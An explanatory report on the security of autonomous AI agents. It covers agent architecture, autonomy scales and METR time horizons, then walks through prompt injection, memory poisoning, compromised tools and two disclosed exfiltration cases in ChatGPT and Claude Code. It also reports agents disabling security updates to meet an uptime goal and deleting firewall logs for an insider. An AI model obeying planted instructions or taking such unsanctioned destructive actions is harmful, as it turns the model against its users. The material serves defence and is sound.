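# Autonomous AI agents and their security implications

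## How does an AI agent work, and where does security come in?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and adjusting to the results. Today's agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that also powers chatbots. People use agents to write and repair software, research questions on the web, and handle tasks across email, calendars and company databases. Definitions vary in their details, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, offers a broad starting definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to work towards a goal for a user.

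AI agents raise security concerns because they can take actions. When a chatbot makes a mistake, or a stranger tricks it, the result is bad text. An agent in the same position may delete files, approve a payment or forward private mail, using the accounts of the person or company that set it to work.

### The parts of an agent and its loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components of an AI agent: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. On its own, the model can do little more than take in text and produce text. The harness is the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and sequence of steps; some sources call it scaffolding. A tool is any function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). The environment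 is whatever the agent can reach, such as files, websites or a company network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that the same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and that the stakes differ too.

The harness is probably the least familiar of these parts, but it can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites a coding test on which GPT-3.5, an older model, went from 48.1% to 95.1% when developers wrapped it in a repeating loop, beating the stronger GPT-4 answering in a single pass. Liu concludes that anyone assessing an agent has to assess the model and harness together. Anthropic similarly warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

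The harness also manages the agent's memory. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which keeps track of the current task, from long-term storage for later use. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take. In Anthropic's products, a user can allow an action every time, require approval for it, or block it. For example, an agent could read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Some agents also start sub-agents, each of which handles part of the task. In the design the survey describes, a coordinating agent assigns the parts, and the sub-agents share a short-term memory.

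*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes how the parts work together. The harness first builds a prompt containing all the text the model will process: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

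The model only produces requests, and the harness carries them out on the computer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this makes the harness a natural place for checks and logs. The prompt keeps growing as the agent works. Text that a tool returned at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the conversation has approached the maximum length the model can handle (its context window) and the harness has replaced older material with shorter text.

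### A harmless task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small design firm types: "Find the unpaid invoices in my inbox and draft reminders." Copies of the invoices she issues land in her inbox, along with her customers' replies. She has given the agent permission to search and read her mail, to save drafts, and to look at her bookkeeping program without changing it. It may not send anything. The run might go like this:

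| Step | What the agent reads | Who supplied that text | What the agent may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness assembles the first prompt | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the request | The agent's developer, the makers of the tools, the owner | Nothing |
| 2. The model requests a search for "invoice" | Senders and subject lines of 14 messages | The owner, her customers, anyone else who has her address | Nothing |
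| 3. The model requests the full messages | Emails, attached invoices, customers' replies | The same people | At most, the marks that show a message as read |
| 4. The model requests the payment records | Amounts, dates, payment references | The owner, her bank, and the customers who typed the references | Nothing |
| 5. The model writes reminders and requests that the mail tool save them | A confirmation for each draft | The mail provider's software | The drafts folder |
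| 6. The model requests a note in long-term memory about a customer's new billing address | A confirmation | The harness; the address itself came from a customer's email | The memory that later tasks will draw on |
| 7. The model reports back | Everything so far | Everyone above | Nothing; the owner checks the drafts and sends them |

The model sometimes finds messages that do not fit its plan. Say that twelve of the fourteen messages are simple, with nine invoices paid and three unpaid. Of the other two, one is a newsletter about invoicing software, and one is an invoice that the customer disputes. The model can request another search for the customer's name, which may turn up an email in which the owner agreed to a discount, or it can stop and ask her. Anthropic describes a similar turn in an expenses task. The expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, and Claude has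 no record of the limit, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

From the second step onwards, the agent also reads text from people who don't work for the owner, including her customers, the sender of the newsletter and anyone else who writes to her. Their words enter the same prompt as her request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, stresses that language models process trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream. An attacker can therefore write an email that contains instructions and hope that the model follows them, a technique called prompt injection. The sixth step carries a similar risk, because a sentence from a stranger's email may come back in a later task, long after the owner has deleted the email.

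### How this differs from an ordinary program and from a chatbot

An ordinary program could do part of the job. A programmer might write a script that looks for invoice numbers in the inbox, compares them with the payment records and fills in a standard reminder for every number without a match. The script would also draft a reminder for the full sum to the customer with the discount, since nobody wrote a rule for that. But it takes the same steps in the same order every time, so the programmer can work out beforehand what it will open and change. Nobody can predict an agent's actions as exactly, because the model picks each step after the result of the previous one has come in. Liu describes an intermediate form, popular around 2023 and 2024, in which developers fixed the sequence and called on a model only at set points. In the invoice task, the model would only word the reminders.

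A chatbot could word emails about invoices as well as an agent could, but the user would have to find the invoices, paste in the details, copy the answer into an email and press send. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, distinguishes generative AI, whose output people use or act on, from agents, which take actions themselves. NIST, the US standards institute, drew a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where it asked about systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously. Copying and pasting is slow, but it gives the user a chance to check the output. If the chatbot's answer included a suggestion to forward her inbox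 to an unknown address, she would probably notice.

### Some security vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can abuse. NIST's glossary definition also includes weaknesses that an event may trigger by accident, which suits agents, since an agent can run into a flaw that nobody was attacking. An exploit is a working method of abusing the flaw, and a patch is the change that repairs it. A patch protects only those who have installed it, so an exploit may keep working long after the patch is available.

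*Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a system's attack surface as, roughly, the set of ways an attacker can get in. For the invoice agent, it includes the inbox, the software that opens attachments, the link to the bookkeeping program and the memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that every component of an agent widens the attack surface. Adding a tool to make the agent more useful therefore also gives an attacker another possible way in.

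Least privilege is the principle that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. The owner applied it when she let the agent save drafts but not send them. The agencies' guidance illustrates the opposite with an invented procurement agent. To avoid friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews the permissions after launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

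Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of Android phones, where an app usually performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can work out which permissions it needs and ask the user for them at installation. An agent's user describes a new task each time, in ordinary language, and what the task requires may change halfway through. The invoice agent, for example, didn't need access to old correspondence about discounts until it came across the dispute.

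A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent can reach. How much it helps depends on what is inside it. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. An agent running in a sandbox may therefore still have an unguarded route to the outside. The Frontier Model Forum compares two agents compromised by the same prompt injection. The damage is limited if the agent has a tight sandbox and few tool permissions, but if it has broad access to files and stored passwords, the attacker may be able to steal data or change the system.

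### Four roles

An agent can be an attacker's target, an attacker's tool, a source of harm that nobody ordered, or a defender's tool.

If a stranger's email gets the invoice agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them, it has become a hijacked agent, one that an outsider has turned against the person it works for. The owner's ban on sending would stop this particular attack, provided that the mail tool enforces the ban and the agent has no other way to send data out. An offensive agent, by contrast, follows its own operator's instructions to attack computer systems.

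An agent can cause unintended harm without an attacker. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation tells an agent to keep a system running as much of the time as possible, and the agent switches off security updates because they require restarts. This meets the goal as written but leaves the system open to attack. Defenders can also use agents for security work. Lazer and colleagues describe monitoring agents that respond to a suspicious event by fetching more logs and checking related users and machines, whereas older monitoring software would compare the event with fixed rules. They also point out that planning, memory and tool use help attackers as well as defenders.

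The Frontier Model Forum separates attacks on agents from attacks made with agents. Its brief deals with agents deployed for a benign purpose and treats criminals' use of agents to scale up attacks as a distinct problem. NIST made a similar distinction in its request, which covered hostile input, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still cause harm. NIST told respondents not to send feedback on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks and referred them to separate guidelines for model developers.

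The two problems need different remedies because different people control the safeguards. When someone attacks the invoice agent, the owner, the maker of the harness and the mail provider all have reason to stop the attack. The owner can withdraw a permission, the maker can set the harness to require approval before a risky action, and the provider can limit what the mail tool does. The security architecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on people who are willing and able to protect the agent in this way. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets a policy, and a trusted component outside the model checks the agent's actions against it.

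With an offensive agent, the authorised user is the attacker, who will grant every permission, remove the approval steps and write whatever policy suits the attack. Least privilege and sandboxing on the attacker's own machine offer no protection, because the attacker can switch them off. Defence therefore depends on the model's supplier and the intended victims. The supplier can train the model to refuse, watch for abuse and close accounts, although this does not help much if the attacker has downloaded a model and runs it privately. The intended victims can patch their systems, reduce their attack surface and watch for intruders. Making a model follow its operator's instructions more firmly makes it harder to hijack, but also makes it more dependable for an attacker who operates it.

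Some cases fall between the two. The agencies' guidance describes a company agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, which might show an intrusion. The agent deletes them. The insider is using the agent as a tool, but the agent belongs to the company, which could have prevented the deletion by giving it narrower permissions or checking who was asking. When choosing a remedy, it therefore seems more useful to ask who controls the agent than who made the request.

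Many defenses against hijacking also help prevent harm that nobody ordered. A check that blocks the deletion of logs works whether an attacker's text or the model's own error led to the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this point explicitly. But the check can only enforce the policy that somebody wrote. If the agent with the uptime goal has permission to manage updates, the policy may well allow it to switch them off.

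These problems are more serious for agents that work for defenders. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security, and in the same notice listed prompt injection, unintended behaviour and cascading failures among the risks of agents. An agent that investigates intrusions needs access to logs from across the organisation, and one that also responds to intrusions may need the power to disconnect computers from the network. Both would be useful to an attacker who hijacked the agent.

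## What counts as an agent, and how is autonomy measured?

People who work on agent security do not agree on what an agent is. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the term has no settled definition and offers a broad one, based on tool use, only as a working description. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s and points out that researchers may call a system an agent because it uses tools, pursues a goal over many steps or changes its behaviour over time, although each criterion requires a different kind of test. The choice of definition also matters for security because it determines which products a rule or safety test covers.

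### Definitions that draw a line

Perhaps the best-known definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It covers anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang report in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). This includes people, robots, thermostats and even pocket calculators, which detect key presses and respond on their displays. Russell and Norvig accept this breadth because they intend the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. It would be of little help to a company deciding which of its programs need extra controls.

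Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995), defined a weak notion of agency by four properties. An agent works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some shared language (social ability). It responds in time to changes in its environment (reactivity) and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness). A stronger notion, common among AI researchers at the time, also described agents in mental terms such as belief and intention. Even the weak notion excludes a thermostat, because it does not communicate with other agents or take the initiative.

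Stan Franklin and Art Graesser distinguished agents from ordinary software in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996). They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it senses later. The last condition excludes a payroll program because its output normally doesn't affect what it reads next. But a thermostat qualifies, as they acknowledged, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures.

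AI companies now use narrower definitions. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that calls a model at fixed points may well meet OpenAI's definition, because it can accomplish a task independently, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's, because the programmer, not the model, directs the process.

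### Agency as a matter of degree

Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree rather than drawing a line between agents and other systems. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as though it were pursuing an objective, and it plans over long periods. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) profiles each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far it can affect its environment),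 goal complexity and generality.

These accounts don't strictly exclude any system, so whoever writes a rule has to choose the cut-off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has a practical advantage over a single score. Under Shavit and colleagues' definition, adding an approval step makes a system less agentic even though the model and its tools stay the same. In the profile, the approval step could lower the autonomy rating without changing the efficacy rating, so a reader could still see how much damage the system might do if the person approving its actions stopped paying attention.

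### Five test cases

The table applies each wording to five systems. The fixed script passes every refund request to a language model and pays the ones the model approves. The last column uses the scope of NIST's 2026 request for information, which covered AI agents able to make lasting changes outside themselves.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings | Franklin and Graesser | Definitions by degree | Frontier Model Forum | NIST's request |
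|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | Very low | Only if a boiler counts as a tool | No, it contains no AI |
| Fixed script that calls a model | Yes | No, it takes no initiative | Usually no, for the same reason as payroll | Low, though its effects are direct | Arguably yes | Unclear: it changes things, but the sequence is fixed |
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | Borderline, since it waits for a question | Borderline: one search shapes the next, then it stops | Low to middling | Yes | Mostly no |
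| Coding agent that works for hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Yes |
| Group of agents with one goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Yes, if it can change outside systems |

Everyone agrees that the coding agent is an agent. The script and the chatbot are harder to classify, and whether they count as agents is a poor guide to their risk. The refund script barely counts as one, yet a customer who writes a persuasive enough request could still get money the company doesn't owe them. The chatbot falls largely outside NIST's scope because a search changes almost nothing, but the search query leaves the user's system and could contain private information.

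When agents work as a group, it is unclear whether the agent is the group or each of its members. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another agent, so a coordinating agent is the user of its sub-agents. A sub-agent that asks its coordinator to approve every step would then count as having little autonomy, even if no person had looked at the work all day. For security, it makes more sense to measure how much the whole group does without a person.

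### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading systems by their level of automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. Today's best-known scale is SAE J3016, the car industry's standard, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

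Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. They illustrate their five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and keep the model and tools the same. At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At L3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expertise. At L4 the agent contacts the user only when it is blocked, for instance by a login page, or when an action needs approval. At L5 the user can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

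*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels modelled on the car standard. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and offers the scale for discussion. Its level numbers do not match those of Feng and colleagues, as this rough comparison shows.

| What the person does | Feng and colleagues | Reavis |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with advice from the AI | L1 | Level 0 |
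| Approves each action | L1 | Level 1 |
| Shares or approves a plan | L2 | Level 2 |
| Gives advice while the agent leads | L3 | No exact match |
| Handles exceptions | L4 | Level 3 |
| Monitors, and can stop the agent | L5 | Level 4 |
| Gives only strategic oversight, while the AI sets its own goals | No exact match | Level 5 |

A supplier who advertises a "Level 4 agent" could mean one that asks before risky actions or one that a person merely monitors. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "level" differently. Its first level covers reasoning and memory, the second adds action through tools, and the third consists of agents working together. A group of agents that stopped for human approval at every step would still be at the top level.

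Reavis likes the car standard because regulators, manufacturers and insurers understand what "Level 2" requires of a driver, and because the controls can grow stricter as the level rises. The comparison is limited because a self-driving car has one kind of job, whereas an office agent may summarise a memo and change a payment system on the same day. Drones seem the better model, since the frameworks Reavis describes for them also cover the mission, the surroundings and the consequences of failure. A drone flying itself over a city faces stricter requirements than one under direct human control in the countryside.

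### Capability, permission and supervision

A single level of autonomy can combine three separate facts about an agent. Capability is what the agent can succeed at. Permission is what its tools and accounts let it do. Supervision is how far a person directs, checks or can stop its work. A company can change permission and supervision within hours without changing the model.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish it from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

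However, their proposed test blurs the first of these distinctions. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. The level depends on the least help the agent needed to pass. An incompetent agent that a company leaves running overnight would therefore get a low autonomy level, even though it works without supervision. An auditor would have to look at the deployment to learn how much help an agent actually gets.

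According to Reavis, an agent that acts alone within set limits poses little risk if its actions are minor and easy to undo, but a large risk if it moves money or runs code on live systems. Reavis calls this difference "capability", though much of it is permission. Reavis also wants software to enforce the limits. A policy that an agent may change only test systems won't stop it from changing live ones if its account works on both.

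Users can also approve an agent's actions without reading the requests, so a record of approval is weak evidence of supervision. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some approval steps create an illusion of oversight because users click through them. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about L4 agents and ask how anyone would notice a misaligned agent gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

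### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of progress in agents is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then gives the model a harness and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success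 is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

where a and b are numbers estimated for each model. The chance is one half when a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b), which can be large if success falls off slowly as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

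The latest figure for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about one human working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this figure to The Information's coverage of METR's November 2026 update, and puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

The week is a rough figure, because long tasks are hard to calibrate. In METR's January 2026 suite, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the others relied on estimates. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents that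 update, but says that measuring such capabilities is becoming more difficult.

Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though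 both are tenfold gains, so equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability.

METR's original tasks were also tidy, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer could check. The November update added work that needs judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models improved at designing evaluations over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own everyday work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

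*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons were converted from a general capability index, so the comparison does not directly test METR's own measurements. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a week-long horizon can replace an employee for a week.

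For security, the bigger omission is that the time horizon measures only capability, not what an agent is allowed to access in a real company, whether anyone is watching it, or what happens when it fails. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for an agent that runs a payroll, but might be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index collects some of the missing information about deployed products. For the 2025 edition, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents using public material and correspondence with their developers. They found far more information about what the agents could do than about their safety. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety testing, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents they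 placed at the frontier of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Some of these developers may have run tests and kept the results private, so the Index cannot show that the agents are unsafe. But a customer choosing between them would have little safety information to compare. A safety report on the underlying model is not enough, since the harness, tools and permissions also affect what an agent does.

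### Is "agentic" a marketing label?

A sceptic could say that definitions of "agent" disagree because the word exists to sell things. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument about "artificial intelligence". Bender says John McCarthy and colleagues needed one label for several unrelated research problems when they applied for funding for a 1956 workshop, and the term has grouped unlike technologies together ever since. The argument could also apply to "agentic", because sellers gain from using the same exciting word for different systems. Reavis observes that an "AI agent" may be a chatbot that drafts replies for a person to review, or a system that changes live software without approval.

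The objection seems right about the word "agent", and security teams can largely accept it. They don't need to settle whether the refund script is an agent before they limit how much it can pay out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a tool's risk by what data it can reach, what it can change and whether it can communicate with the outside. A company can check all of these from its account settings. It can also test which actions are reversible by trying to restore a deleted file or cancel a payment, and count how many actions go ahead without a person seeing them.

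On those measures, the refund script may need tighter control than a coding agent that works for hours in a sandbox on a copy of the code, with a person reviewing the result. The definitions by degree would rank them in the opposite order. Capability matters as well as access and supervision, because a more capable model may find uses for the same permissions that nobody foresaw when granting them. A company that upgrades the model would need to check the permissions again, even if no settings changed.

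## How can an outsider hijack someone else's agent?

An outsider usually hijacks an agent by putting text into something its model will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the model's inner workings. Attackers can also exploit the agent's memory or tools, sometimes without manipulating the model.

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

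Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer in its database, a careful programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's name and supplies the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the name, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name. Processors can similarly mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites both as examples of a separation that agents lack.

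The problem is old. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST's request, that computers store programs and data in the same memory, and that each new kind of computing platform has brought the problem back in a new form. They consider language-model agents perhaps the most severe case so far.

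A model processes an agent's whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes each new token from everything before it. Developers mark where the instructions, the user's request and each tool's output begin, and they train models to give the developer's and user's words priority over a web page's. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that nothing enforces. A well-chosen passage in a web page can therefore still change the model's output.

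Li and colleagues say that plain text acts as code in an agent because it affects which tools the agent calls next. Some of this text doesn't exist until the agent is running, so nobody can review it beforehand the way a programmer would review a script.

Agents often need to follow instructions from people other than their user, so developers can't simply train the model to ignore all such instructions. A coding agent that has to install a program must follow the installation guide. If a customer of the design firm writes, "Please send future invoices to our new office", the invoice agent should probably take notice. The model therefore has to judge whether the writer has the authority to make that particular request, but text in a prompt carries little reliable evidence of who wrote it.

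### Direct and indirect injection

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. Someone might try this on a shop's customer-service agent to get a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves instructions in an outside source, and the agent retrieves them while working for someone else, who may never see them.

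In 2023, before today's agents existed, developers were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" that year and showed that an attacker could remotely steer such a chatbot through a page it was likely to read.

The indirect form is the bigger worry for anyone who uses an agent, because the attacker can use the victim's accounts. It is also easy to repeat. Anthropic notes in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

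Models seem to resist prompt injection less well when it arrives through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly in the chat and higher rates for these indirect attacks.

A hijacked agent can do damage that is harder to spot than data theft, the usual example. Li and colleagues describe an agent that buys from one supplier although another offers the same quality for less. The user gets a working product and an ordinary receipt, so they have no obvious reason to suspect that a web page influenced the choice.

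### Poisoned memory

An injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, but an agent's long-term memory can carry it into later tasks, where it looks like something the agent learned from its user. Zhang and colleagues warn that such dormant threats can get past safety filters that check only immediate input.

An outsider can poison an agent's memory with a false statement instead of a command. Suppose someone emails the invoice agent that a certain customer always pays by a private arrangement, and the agent records this and stops drafting reminders to that customer. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the false statement, and the owner might not notice until she did her accounts.

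### Compromised tools and add-ons

The Frontier Model Forum says a compromised tool can do harm directly through its code, and also through its output, which goes straight into the model's prompt and can carry an injection. An attacker can also alter a tool's description, which the model reads when it decides which tool to use. Li and colleagues list this among the ways to make an agent choose the wrong tool.

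Add-ons may also have far more power than their purpose suggests. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's files and messaging apps. Its plugins run inside the central program that handles sessions and connections, with all of that program's privileges. Someone who installs a plugin for a minor convenience is therefore trusting its maker with everything the central program can do.

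Some attacks on agent software bypass the model entirely, so even a model that resisted every injection would not prevent them. Li and colleagues cite an OpenClaw flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, report flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that attackers could exploit through a project's configuration files. Opening an untrusted project could run the attacker's commands and expose the key to an Anthropic account.

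### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The folder also held billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote them. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write there.

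An agent holds its user's permissions while reading requests from many other people. An access check identifies only the agent, not the person whose request prompted the action. When a stranger's email leads the agent to open a confidential contract, the file system allows it because the owner gave the agent access to her contracts.

Hardy's compiler had a narrow job, so a programmer could work out which inputs might confuse it. That is harder with an agent, which accepts requests in ordinary language for almost anything its tools can do. The problem also grows when one agent can ask a more privileged agent for help.

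### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison coined "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a stranger's email can get an agent to forward sensitive mail only if the agent has all three. Removing any one of them would stop the attack, though it would often make the agent somewhat less useful.

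The invoice agent has the first two, since it reads private mail and strangers write to it. It may also have the third, outside communication, even though it cannot send email. If the mail program loads pictures from the web or the agent can open links, those requests go to outside servers and may carry information. An owner who checks only whether the agent can send email could easily miss this.

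The trifecta is a useful test for leaks, but it also misses attacks that don't steal data, so an agent that passes it may still be dangerous. A hijacked invoice agent could put the attacker's bank account into the payment reminders, and the owner might send them to her customers without noticing. That attack needs untrusted content and permission to write drafts, but no private data has to leave the firm. Deleting files requires no outside communication either.

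### Two disclosed cases

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that a security researcher demonstrated on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document, text there caused it to save the attacker's instructions using its memory feature, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. From then on, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in new conversations.

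The attack worked because the app could do three things that most users would not have thought of as permissions: save a memory based on text from a stranger, load memories into later conversations, and contact outside servers. OpenAI had introduced a check on outgoing links in December 2023, but only the web version enforced it, and the Mac app shipped later without it.

The researcher reported in May 2024 that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. A full demonstration of the data theft followed in June. In September, OpenAI released a fix that closed the channel through which data had been leaving. Websites could still plant memories, and Embrace The Red advised users to review theirs regularly. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later demonstration in which a shared file planted instructions in ChatGPT's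 memory, and ChatGPT then leaked sensitive data before answering each user query.

The second case is Claude Code, which runs on a developer's computer and can read its files. Those files often include API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran commands on a list of supposedly safe ones without asking. One of these could send data to an outside server. An attacker who hid instructions in a code file could therefore make Claude Code read the developer's keys and send them out without a confirmation prompt.

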